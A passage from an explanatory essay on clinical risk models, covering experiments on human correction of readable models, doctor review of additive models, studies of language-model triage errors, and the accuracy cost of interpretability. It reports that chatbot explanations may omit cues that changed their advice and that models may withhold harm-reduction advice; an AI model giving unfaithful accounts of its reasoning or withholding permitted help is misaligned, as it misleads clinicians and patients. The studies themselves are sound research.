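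Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreating acute respiratory failure may do more harm than overtreating it. A hospital that adopted this safeguard because it improved overall accuracy could still undertreat more patients. The researchers also used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. Software used in practice would have to estimate which predictions were wrong, so it would let some wrong ones through.

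### Three bathrooms and one bedroom

The clinicians in these experiments never saw the models themselves. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people are better at correcting a model when they can read its formula. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

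The simplest version of the model used two inputs, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some participants saw these numbers and others saw only the predicted price, which was the same for both groups. In the first three experiments, some participants saw a version with eight inputs instead.

Seeing the two-input formula helped people guess what the model would predict, but it did not make them follow good predictions more closely. The researchers then showed them a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, although few buyers would pay that much. People who could see the formula corrected the inflated price less than people who could not.

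This happened in three of the four experiments. The exception was the third, in which participants wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they saw the model. In the fourth, the researchers showed some participants a warning in red that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. With the warning, people corrected the price more, and the difference between those who saw the formula and those who did not was no longer significant. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from noticing that the apartment was unusual.

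The researchers recruited members of the public online and paid them between $1.00 and $2.50. Doctors know far more about pneumonia than these people knew about Manhattan property, and they have more reason to be careful, so we can't use the results to estimate how often a doctor would miss a mistake. But the results are a reason to doubt that showing people a model's formula will, by itself, make them better at correcting its mistakes. They also suggest two inexpensive changes a hospital could test: asking doctors for their own estimate first and flagging unusual patients.

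The researchers easily found the model's weakness by reading its formula. They saw the large amount it assigned to each bathroom and chose apartments that would produce a bad prediction. They say this would have been harder with a black-box model. The formula that helped them find the model's faults hindered people who were trying to price a single apartment. This result is the clearest experimental support for treating review before use and review at the bedside as different tasks.

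### Data scientists who explained the fault away

Reviewers with time and the right graphs can still miss a fault. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) planted faults in 1994 American census data and trained models on it to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. For example, they imitated a careless repair of missing values by replacing the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age. The models then learned that 38-year-olds were unusually likely to have a high income.

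Eleven data scientists at a large technology company examined the data and a model, six using graphs of an additive model and five using SHAP charts of a black-box model. The researchers asked them about each of six common problems and counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing the problem. Even by this generous standard, they noticed only 2.5 of the six on average, and only four of the eleven noticed the problem with age. One participant saw the jump on an additive model's graph and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

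Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it no less ready for use. About two thirds of all participants rated the model favourably for deployment. Only 1.9% could accurately describe the scores on the graphs of single inputs.

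Nori, Jenkins and Caruana, three of the study's authors, had worked on the additive modelling package it tested, so they had no obvious reason to make the package look bad. The additive graphs did better than the SHAP charts in some ways. People who used them answered more questions correctly and were more sceptical of the model when the names had been rearranged. People with more machine learning experience were less willing to deploy the model.

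The study did not involve medicine, and its participants were not experts on income. A lung specialist looking at a model's asthma term has much stronger expectations than a data scientist looking at a census graph. But the study shows that if a hospital leaves the review to its technical staff, they may see a strange pattern and think of a reason why it makes sense instead of investigating it.

### Doctors who read a whole model

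Few researchers have asked doctors to review a readable model before use. *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022) cites a review of 42 studies of explainable AI based on electronic health records. Only nine used a model that was itself readable, and only three reported that human experts had confirmed the results.

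Hegselmann's team did carry out such a review, on a much larger scale than the video call in which one doctor helped edit the pneumonia and sepsis models. They wanted to predict which patients would return to intensive care or die within three days of moving to an ordinary ward. A doctor could use the prediction to decide who is ready to leave intensive care, so an estimate that was too low would lead to under-triage.

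They trained an explainable boosting machine, the additive model described earlier, on 15,589 intensive care stays at a German university hospital. The records contained 1,423 possible inputs, too many for anyone to review, so the researchers had the computer choose at most 80 single-input curves and 20 pair terms.

The reviewers were two senior physicians and the model's developer. They agreed in advance on the kinds of problem that could justify removing a term. For each term, they then discussed what it showed, recorded any problems, and decided whether to keep it. The finished model used 67 inputs and had an AUC of 0.680, compared with 0.681 for a version with 80 curves from before the review.

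An almost unchanged AUC means the model could rank past patients about as well without the discarded terms. It doesn't show that those terms were dangerous or that the remaining ones are safe. Hegselmann and colleagues conclude that this kind of inspection can help find and remove problematic terms, which seems fair. But they had no list of the model's real faults to check the reviewers' decisions against, so they couldn't tell how many the team had missed. Another team might also have removed different terms.

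A better test would be to hide known dangerous patterns in an additive clinical model and count how many of them doctors find. No one seems to have published such an experiment. The claim that doctors will find the next pattern like the asthma one therefore rests on a few examples and the general argument that they can see every term in the model.

### Would a doctor recognise the pattern?

Asthma was an easy case because the doctors at the Pittsburgh meeting already knew that the rule contradicted medical knowledge. In an invented example that would be harder to notice, a model learns that pneumonia patients with a normal blood oxygen reading on arrival have a low risk of death. Of 1,000 such patients in the records, 900 were breathing ordinary air, and 2% of them died. The other 100 had normal readings only because the ambulance crew had given them oxygen. They continued to get it in hospital,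 and 5% of them died.

The records contain the reading but not the oxygen treatment, so the model gives all 1,000 patients the average risk of 2.3%. If the 100 patients on oxygen would have a 20% risk of death at home without it, a hospital that followed the model and sent them home could expect 20 deaths among them instead of five. As with asthma, the low risk depends on treatment, but the oxygen curve doesn't look odd. An expert who reviewed it would probably approve it, because a normal reading is usually a good sign.

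The doctor at the bedside would probably catch this mistake, because the patient is wearing an oxygen mask. Neither kind of review can fully replace the other, because the expert can more easily find errors in the model's terms, and the bedside doctor facts about the patient that the model doesn't have.

*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* reports that a closer look at a model of deaths in intensive care showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of death. The visit doesn't endanger anybody. Priests often come when a patient is already expected to die, so the pattern may be quite accurate in the hospital that supplied the records. But a dying patient who didn't want a priest would get a lower predicted risk than an equally ill patient who did, and the predictions could go wrong if the customs around visits changed. A doctor who knows how a ward works could see this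 without special medical knowledge.

Experts can also delete patterns that are true. Suppose a model learns that pneumonia patients without a fever die more often than those with a moderate one, because some frail patients are too weak to develop a fever. A reviewer who sees fever as the danger sign might assume this pattern is a mistake and remove it. Take a patient whose log odds of death are −2, of which +0.5 comes from having no fever. Removing that 0.5 lowers the predicted risk from 11.9% to 7.6%. If the software recommends admission above 10%, it would have correctly recommended admitting this patient before the edit, but would now recommend sending them home.

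If a reviewer wrongly deletes a term that raises the predicted risk, some patients may go home when they need a bed, whereas wrongly deleting a term that lowers it will keep some patients in hospital unnecessarily. A hospital that is mainly worried about under-triage should therefore want stronger evidence before it deletes a surprising term that raises predicted risk than before it deletes one that lowers it.

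Reviewers should also be suspicious of terms that lower the predicted risk, even when they look normal. For each one, they can ask whether the patients it describes received extra care that they would lose at home. Asking this would have exposed the oxygen pattern as well as the asthma one, provided that one of the reviewers knew what the ambulance crews were doing.

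## Do language models advise too little care?

Large language models, which include chatbots such as ChatGPT, have no terms that a person can read and review one by one, but doctors and patients still consult them. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% of American physicians use language models, partly for writing notes and partly for second opinions. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets Americans connect their medical records to the chatbot. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure of about 40 million people a day seeking health advice. Neither figure measures how often people act on the answers.

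### Advice without a risk or a threshold

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores to probabilities:

P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. The program draws a token, adds it to the text and starts again.

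Suppose Margaret describes her pneumonia to a chatbot that must answer C (see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours) or D (go to the emergency department now), and D scores 1 point higher than C. At a temperature of 1, the chatbot has a 73% chance of answering D. At 0.7, a setting several researchers use, the chance is 81%, so about 19 of every 100 patients who sent the same message would get C.

The 1-point difference between the scores is the log odds of printing one letter instead of another, not the log odds of death. The chatbot doesn't have to calculate Margaret's risk, and nobody has set a threshold for it. The Pittsburgh group wrote down how many needless admissions it would accept to avoid one death. In a language model, that balance depends on billions of weights that training adjusted for other purposes. If Margaret asks for her risk, the chatbot will print a number, but it produces that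 number as it does any other text and needn't base its advice on it. The model also has no asthma weight that someone could set to zero. Shapley values and heat maps can score the words in her message, but with the same drawbacks as for doctors' notes.

### Two emergencies behind a headline

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested the new product on 9 to 11 January 2026. Their log recorded the underlying model as a version of GPT-5 mini. They wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in one version with test results and one without, and varied the patient's race, sex and circumstances in 16 ways, which made 960 messages. Three doctors used published guidelines to decide the right level of care. For half of the messages they accepted only one answer:

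| Right level of care | Responses | Too little care | Right | Too much care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | – | 35.2% | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 6.2% | 93.0% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 1.2% | 76.9% | 21.9% |
| Emergency department now | 64 | 51.6% | 48.4% | – |

The 51.6% made the news. Over all 480 responses, though, ChatGPT Health recommended too much care in 24.8% and too little in 9.0%.

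The emergency figure comes from only two scenarios. ChatGPT Health under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, in 5 of 32. The researchers also tested stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, and ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses. Across all six emergencies, it under-triaged in 33 of 192 responses, or 17%.

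The errors again involve asthma, but nothing in the study connects them with the pneumonia records. Ramaswamy and colleagues distinguish emergencies with unmistakable signs from those where the danger lies in how the illness is developing, and both asthma and ketoacidosis were of the second kind. This could plausibly explain the difference, though two scenarios are too few to establish it.

### How the answer format changes the rate

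The researchers made ChatGPT Health choose one letter, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much this mattered. They couldn't get ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they gave the 60 basic cases to six other models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are the under-triage rates for the asthma and ketoacidosis cases:

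| Message | Answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with an explanation | 16.7% |
| Original, without the answer rules | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 20.8% |

Two language models read the free-text answers and converted them to letters. Every answer to the rewritten messages that they marked as too little care was a C. For ketoacidosis without test results, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones now, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient couldn't measure them. Under that advice, someone without a meter would go immediately. The advice is reasonable if the patient reads to the end and follows the conditions. The experiment didn't test whether patients would do that.

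A doctor who checked a sample of answers also doubted that the asthma patient needed the emergency department, because the patient could speak in full sentences after four doses from his inhaler. Some of the measured under-triage may therefore reflect disagreement between doctors.

The answer format didn't always shift the results in the same direction. In a separate experiment with a different asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 answers when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from none to 25. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had concluded from this experiment that natural conversation corrects triage errors, but they withdrew the claim after the larger test. They also acknowledge that the models generated a new answer for each format, so the advice itself may have changed along with the scoring.

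Across all 60 rewritten cases with free-text answers, the judges marked 9.5% of answers as advising too little care and 11.8% as advising too much. These results come from newer models and are more favourable than the headline about ChatGPT Health, but they are not a test of that product, and developers have released further models since.

### More care than doctors, but less steady advice

Other comparisons with doctors also find that language models tend to recommend too much care. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked five models and ten doctors whether patients should manage at home, see a clinician in person, or get a test or referral. The correct answer was the majority view of three doctors. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the doctors did.

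GPT-4o gave the correct answer 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the doctors, whose votes had determined the correct answers. Not every model erred on the side of caution. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, made more harmful errors about home care when the researchers reworded some messages.

The changes swapped or removed the patient's gender, or made the message more emotional or more hesitant. Rewording can accidentally alter the medical content, so the researchers also measured accuracy on just the cases where the doctors' majority answer stayed the same. In these cases, average accuracy rose by 0.8 percentage points for the doctors but fell by 1.3 points for MedGemma-27B, 3.5 for Llama-3.3-70B, 3.6 for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) also reports that models tend to recommend too much care and to be too sensitive to wording.

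An earlier study had raised a more specific alarm about under-triage. In 2025, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, in *The Medium is the Message*, altered 208 patient messages in nine ways, including typos, extra spaces and colourful language. They tested GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med. Because a model can change its answer by chance, they first measured how often the advice changed when they sent the same message again. These are the average increases over that baseline for advice about managing at home, in percentage points:

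| Alteration | Advice changed | Care reduced | Care wrongly reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all nine | 7.3 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The models also wrongly recommended managing at home to women more often than to men. MIT's *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes the main result as a 7 to 9 percent increase in self-management suggestions. This overstates the increase, which was closer to 5 percentage points, because the figure of about 7 counts changes in both directions.

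A model can recommend too much care overall and still miss patients who need it, and rewording patients' messages can increase both errors. Suppose 60 of 100 patients need a visit, and a model recommends one for 75 people, including 58 of those 60. When the messages are reworded, it recommends a visit for 78 people but includes only 55 of the 60. Needless visits rise from 17 to 23, and missed patients rise from 2 to 5.

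The 2026 study is stronger evidence, because doctors read the altered messages too. In the 2025 study, a small language model classified the recommendation in each free-text answer, and the measures of reduced care leave out changes towards more care. Neither study included a model released in 2026.

Demographic labels can also change the advice. Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions with the same medical facts but different descriptions of the patient. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. These differences don't measure under-triage, because they don't show which group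 got the right advice. But if poor patients need imaging as much as rich patients do, recommending it to them less often means too little care.

### What the advice leaves out

Doctors who ask for a second opinion usually want advice on more than where to treat the patient. Wu and colleagues measured what language models omit from such advice. They took 100 cases from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, altered them to protect the patients' identities, and listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take. At least three doctors rated each action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher counted as harm by omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower counted as harm by commission.

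The researchers tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical literature before answering, in tests that ran into June 2026. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm. The four clinical tools had the lowest rates. Omissions made up more than 80% of these errors. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was safer than no advice.

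Omissions here include more than under-triage. An omission could be a missing referral to the emergency department, but many concerned counselling and follow-up. The grading program also often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Most of the cases were puzzling but not urgent, so the results provide little evidence about emergencies.

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 American doctors each wrote plans for six cases. The doctors scored higher with access to GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources. Even with GPT-5.4, they scored lower than the best models did alone, partly because they left out appropriate recommendations it had given them. The study graded written plans, not the care of real patients. Its co-author Sumant Ranji, who directs a patient safety centre in San Francisco, argues in *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage*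 that human clinicians still outperform language models in real-world triage.

How much a model leaves out can depend on the subject. *IatroBench* (2026) scores harm by omission from 0 to 4. GPT-5.2 averages 0.7 over ten "golden hour" scenarios, named for the period when emergency treatment matters most, and 1.8 over nine "harm reduction" scenarios. Claude Opus averages 0.5 and 0.7 on the same two groups. Harm reduction usually means making a risky activity less dangerous, and a developer may have trained a model to avoid such topics, so the model could withhold useful advice without having underestimated the danger. The scores can't confirm this, and many of them are based on a single answer.

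### Does the written reasoning reveal the cause?

Unlike the Pittsburgh network, a chatbot can write out reasons for its advice. The reasons are *faithful* if they describe what produced the answer. They can be medically sensible without being faithful, because the model generates them as text that may not match the calculation behind the answer.

Researchers can test faithfulness by adding a cue that shouldn't matter, then checking whether the advice changes and whether the written reasons mention the cue. Suppose a tester adds "my husband thinks it's nothing" to 100 messages, and 20 answers change from "go to hospital" to "wait". If repeated runs without the cue always give the original advice, the cue caused all 20 changes. If only five of the 20 explanations mention the husband, the other 15 leave out a cause of the advice, and a doctor reading them might see only that the patient was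 breathing comfortably.

The ChatGPT Health study includes the first half of such a test. Some messages contained an "anchoring" statement, meant to pull the judgement in one direction. In borderline cases, the recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 responses with the statement and 8 of 240 without it. The statement therefore affected the advice, but the supplement quotes some explanations without counting how many mentioned it, so it's unclear whether the explanations were faithful. The two studies of tone and gender also measured changes in advice, but not whether the models gave tone or gender as a reason.

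Several of the quoted explanations for ketoacidosis mentioned stable vital signs or normal kidney results as reassuring. When the researchers left out all test results and vital signs, under-triage fell from 5 of 16 responses to none. This fits the explanations, but the two versions differed in too many ways to identify which detail mattered.

For asthma, the explanations repeatedly mentioned that the patient could speak in full sentences. One version of the case also included low oxygen, poor airflow and a carbon dioxide level that Ramaswamy and colleagues considered a sign of approaching respiratory failure. Adding these findings reduced under-triage only from 15 of 16 responses to 13. The explanations often recommended prompt care while the letter allowed a wait of up to 48 hours. DHInsights, a health technology outlet, notes that the text included dangerous findings that the final recommendation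 didn't reflect. Someone who checked only whether the explanation mentioned the danger could have approved the wrong advice.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues summarise a study that looked for a cause inside small open models. Internal features that respond to medical concepts were active while the models read a case, but inactive when they chose a letter. This weakens the assumption that the medical facts in a model's explanation determined the letter it chose. ChatGPT Health is a different system, so the finding may not apply to it.

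### Changing one detail at a time

A language model has no terms to read and gives no reasons a tester can rely on, but the tester can change one detail of a case and compare the advice. Switching the asthma input on and off in the Pittsburgh network works the same way. Because a language model's answers vary by chance, the tester has to send each version many times, each time in a new conversation.

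Suppose a hospital tests a chatbot with Margaret's message:

| Sentence added to the message | Answers advising hospital today |
|---|---|
| None | 19 of 20 |
| "I have asthma." | 11 of 20 |
| "I have hay fever." | 19 of 20 |

If asthma made no difference, a gap as large as that between 19 and 11 would occur less than once in a hundred such tests. The hay fever version shows that the drop doesn't come from simply adding a sentence about her medical history. Asthma is no reason to keep someone with pneumonia at home, so the hospital should treat this drop as a fault. A change in tone or spelling should not shift the result in either direction.

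Twenty answers are enough to reveal a large effect, but a tester would need roughly 700 answers to each version to detect a fall from 90% to 85%, about the size of the shifts in the 2025 study. They would also have to repeat the comparison with other patients, since asthma might lower the urgency only for people who are breathing fast. Wu and colleagues ran a similar test on a larger scale. For each of the 100 cases, specialists chose ten changes that shouldn't affect the recommendations, and every system did worse on the altered cases.

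To try to correct the fault, the hospital could add an instruction that the model reads before every message, which is the closest equivalent to deleting a term from an interpretable model. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tried an instruction that told the models to consider how serious a condition might be separately from how soon the patient needed to be seen. In a single run, GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0% accuracy on the rewritten cases with the instruction, compared with 74.2% without it. But an instruction applies to every patient, so the hospital would have to repeat all its tests to find out which patients now got worse advice.

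ChatGPT Health under-triaged ketoacidosis more often when the message included test results. The six models that Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested under-triaged it less often with test results when they answered in free text. All 12 answers recommended the emergency department when the message included the results, but no more than half did without them.

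## Do readable models cost accuracy, and can testing replace explanation?

A hospital can judge a chatbot only by testing it. But to predict deaths from a table of ages, diagnoses and blood results, developers can train either a readable model or a black box on the same data. The readable model would be a poor choice if it missed many more of the patients who need treatment. Even if it were just as accurate, the hospital could ask why anyone needs to read a model that has done well in a trial.

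### Accuracy on tables of patient data

In 2019, Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 studies comparing logistic regression with machine learning for clinical prediction. They found no overall benefit from machine learning, which performed better only in the comparisons with a high risk of bias. Rudin, Chen and colleagues cite this review when they argue that most methods do about equally well on *tabular data*, where each column is a meaningful variable such as age. The pneumonia project's comparisons mostly fit that pattern.

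Logistic regression now has stronger competitors. *Boosted trees* add up many small corrections, as the explainable boosting machine (EBM) does, but each tree can mix many inputs, so nobody can draw the result as a set of curves. A *tabular foundation model* is a neural network trained in advance on millions of simulated tables. It takes a table of past patients as a prompt and predicts a new patient's risk without further training. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reported that one such model, TabPFN, beat all earlier methods by a wide margin on tables of up to 10,000 rows.

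*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest recent test that includes a readable additive model. It compared 16 methods on 51 datasets and gave each method an Elo rating, as in chess, where a lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss. It rated the methods with default settings, and again after trying 200 other settings and combining the best.

| Method | Elo, default settings | Elo, tuned and combined | Average gap to the best method |
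|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 1202 | 1292 | 14.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1206 | 1532 | 8.3% |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1246 | 1569 | 6.4% |

With default settings, the EBM and the boosted trees were practically tied. After tuning, LightGBM led the EBM by 240 points, which means it would beat the EBM on about four datasets in five.

A method that wins often may still win by only a small margin. The last column shows how much lower the error was for each dataset's best method than for the tuned method. For a yes-or-no outcome, the error is 1 minus the AUC. If an EBM had an AUC of 0.850, its error would be 0.150, and the best method's error would be 14.4% lower, or 0.128, which is an AUC of 0.872. By the same arithmetic, LightGBM would have an AUC of about 0.860, so the readable EBM would trail LightGBM by about 0.01 and the best method by about 0.02.

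Most of the datasets were not medical, and the benchmark left out data that change over time or between populations. Several of the researchers had developed methods that compete with the EBM, though they took the EBM's tuning options from its developers. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) were more positive about readable models. They compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning methods on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Both results can be right, since a readable model can match the black boxes on many datasets and still be slightly less accurate on average.

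The clinical benchmarks of 2026 are less useful than they could be because two of the largest left out additive models. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN with 12 older methods on 12 tasks, such as predicting survival with cancer. Among the older methods, boosted trees were best on 11 tasks and logistic regression on none. TabPFN beat the best older method on two tasks and lost on ten, mostly by less than 0.02 of AUC. These results are good evidence that two kinds of black box are about equally accurate on such data, but they provide little evidence about readable models.

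Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction*, tested ten methods on eight datasets from one Chinese hospital. On one dataset, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.831 and TabPFN had 0.887. On another, logistic regression had 0.785 and the best method, a form of boosted trees, had 0.786. The loss in AUC from choosing logistic regression therefore ranged from almost nothing to 0.056 within the same hospital. More complex models weren't always more accurate. On the first dataset, a neural network called TabNet had an AUC of 0.350, far worse than guessing.

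A developer who finds one readable method inaccurate should try others before giving up. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared only readable methods, on 216 datasets. Additive models were among the best at predicting quantities, but no method was consistently best at predicting yes-or-no outcomes such as death. The characteristics of a dataset also did little to predict which method would work best.

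AUC doesn't measure calibration, which is harder to check because nobody knows a real patient's true risk. In *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim (2026) therefore simulated patients whose true risks he had set. He compared three foundation models with a version of logistic regression adapted for small samples. In most of his 48 main scenarios, all four models' predictions were about equally close to the true risks. But when only 3% of patients had the event and the models learned from 3,000 patients, one foundation model, TabICLv2, predicted an average risk of about 2.4%, an underestimate that would lead clinicians to send too many patients home.

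A readable model can still be poorly calibrated. When trained on only 200 patients, the additive model was the worst calibrated of all the methods, with predictions off by 4 to 5 percentage points on average. The adapted logistic regression was off by 2 to 4 points. A small hospital might therefore do better with a few fixed weights than with flexible curves.

### Images and free text

A single pixel in an image means nothing by itself. A tumour can appear anywhere in a mammogram, so a doctor couldn't sensibly read a curve for any one pixel. Free text has a similar problem. A model that gives every word its own weight can't distinguish "asthma, no fever" from "fever, no asthma", because both phrases contain the same words.

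Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision. For images, she and her colleagues recommend neural networks with some readable structure rather than additive models. Some of these networks, for example, compare part of a new image with similar parts of training images. Rudin and her colleagues say that networks with readable structure can match the accuracy of ordinary ones, even on difficult benchmarks.

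These networks are readable in a weaker sense than an additive model. A radiologist can see which old image the network used for comparison and object that it shows a different disease. But the network still measures the similarity through calculations that nobody can follow, much like the first part of a concept bottleneck model. A hospital that only wants to see intermediate steps like these may lose little accuracy, but no competitive model lets it read the whole calculation from pixel to diagnosis.

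### Are there many equally good models?

Rudin's argument for readable models relies on benchmarks and also on an idea from the statistician Leo Breiman, who suggested that for many problems a large number of different models have nearly the lowest possible error. Researchers call this collection the *Rashomon set*, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Semenova and colleagues showed that the larger the set, the more likely it is to include a readable model. If so, a developer who has found an accurate black box could often find a readable model that is about as accurate by searching longer.

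Rudin supports this with two examples. COMPAS, the proprietary software that American courts use, needs more than 130 pieces of information, but a list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts new arrests about as accurately. She also worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the methods differed by at most 1%. Reading the results then helped the team correct the data and discard false assumptions, which improved the predictions more than changing the method had. A benchmark on fixed data can't measure this benefit. The team's most accurate models in the end were small, readable ones.

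The argument applies only when the set is large, though, and a developer rarely knows whether it is before searching. The search can also be slow. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found that methods designed to produce especially simple models took much longer to train. Rudin, Chen and colleagues themselves say that very small models almost always lose some accuracy. Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had never encountered a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box, but her statement is based on her own projects rather than a survey of medicine.

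In mammography, many models can perform equally well without any of them being readable. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports AUCs of 0.928, 0.928, 0.921 and 0.925 for four different systems on data from Norwegian breast screening. The similar AUCs may mean that the systems are close to the limit of what the images can reveal, but they don't make any of the systems readable to a radiologist.

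Models with equal accuracy can also differ in safety. Some accurate pneumonia models lower the predicted risk for patients with asthma and others don't, and a test on past records barely distinguishes them. This is a reason not to choose a model by its AUC alone. It is also why a hospital can usually correct a dangerous term with little loss of accuracy. When Wang and colleagues raised the predicted risk for patients over 100, accuracy fell by only 0.0004.

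### What is a hundredth of AUC worth?

Suppose 100 patients come to a hospital with pneumonia, and 10 of them will die unless they are admitted. Pairing each patient who would die with each who would survive gives 10 × 90 = 900 pairs. A model that improves the AUC by 0.01 correctly gives the patient who would die the higher risk in nine more of these pairs.

The effect on patients depends on where the nine pairs fall in the ranking. If one endangered patient who was already going to be admitted moves ahead of nine other patients who were also going to be admitted, nobody's care changes. But if three endangered patients were just below the admission threshold and three safe patients just above it, a better model that swaps the two groups also corrects 3 × 3 = 9 pairs, and three of the ten endangered patients now get a bed.

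The hospital therefore has to compare the models' decisions at its own threshold. On one dataset, Wu, Qi and colleagues found an AUC of 0.831 for logistic regression and 0.883 for boosted trees. At the thresholds they used, logistic regression identified 83.7% of the patients who had the outcome and boosted trees identified 88.1%, or 44 more per 1,000 such patients, with almost the same share of false alarms. On another of their datasets, TabPFN identified only 7.7% of the patients who had the outcome, despite an AUC of 0.846. A lower threshold would have helped the patients it missed far more than a slightly better model.

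The hospital can then weigh the gain against the harm from a pattern that nobody noticed. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, a model that sent home all 300 people with asthma caused 45 extra deaths. Suppose a black box would save five more lives than a readable model by ranking the other patients better. If reading the model were certain to reveal the asthma pattern, the black box would be the better choice only if the chance that it contained such a pattern was below 5/45, or about 11%.

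If reviewers would notice such a pattern only 40% of the time, roughly the rate at which data scientists noticed planted faults in the experiment by Kaur and colleagues, reading the model would prevent 18 of the 45 deaths on average. The black box would then be worth using at any probability below 5/18, or 28%. We can't estimate the real probability from the documented cases, so a hospital can't settle the choice by calculation. But a gain of 0.01 in AUC that changes no decisions isn't worth any risk, while a gain that saves many lives might be.

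### London's argument for testing

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for about 70 years before anyone understood how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London uses these drugs to argue that medicine doesn't generally require explanations. Doctors' knowledge of the causes of disease is often incomplete or wrong, and a treatment with a convincing rationale can fail. Trials that show a benefit are therefore better grounds for using a treatment than a theory of how it works. London thinks software should be judged the same way, and that insisting on interpretability could deprive patients of more accurate decisions.

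London's argument requires more evidence than developers usually have. Researchers learned that aspirin works by giving it to people and observing the results, and a high AUC on old records is not that kind of evidence. The Pittsburgh neural network had been tested only on old records, so his argument would not have justified using it to send patients home. His worry about losing accuracy also matters less for tables of patient data, where the loss is often small, than for images.

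One reply to London is that a drug is the same chemical in every hospital, while a model's performance depends on where it is used. Even if a risk model's weights stay the same, its inputs depend on which tests the local doctors order, and the outcomes depend on how they treat people. Epic's sepsis model did much worse in Michigan than the company had reported. Ebrahim tested models on real clinical data, and none stayed calibrated when the event was more or less common in the new population.

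This reply shows that a model needs local testing, but not that it has to be readable, because Ebrahim's logistic regression, a readable model, had the same problem. Adjusting its predictions with data from 500 local patients largely corrected the problem. In his simulations, adjusting them with data from only 100 patients could make calibration worse. A drug's effectiveness can change too. Antibiotics stop working when bacteria become resistant, which is one reason doctors keep checking them.

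The other main reply is that a trial can show an average benefit even when the treatment or model harms a small group. Drug trials have this weakness too, but researchers who know how the body processes a drug can often predict who is at risk. If the kidneys remove the drug, for example, they know to monitor people with kidney disease. With a black-box model, researchers have no similar way to choose which groups to examine, so an explanation can be useful even to someone who trusts only trials.

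### How large would the trial have to be?

Suppose 3% of the patients in a trial have asthma, half of them are treated with the model's help, and the model doubles their risk of death from 5% to 10%. The number of asthma patients needed in each arm is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

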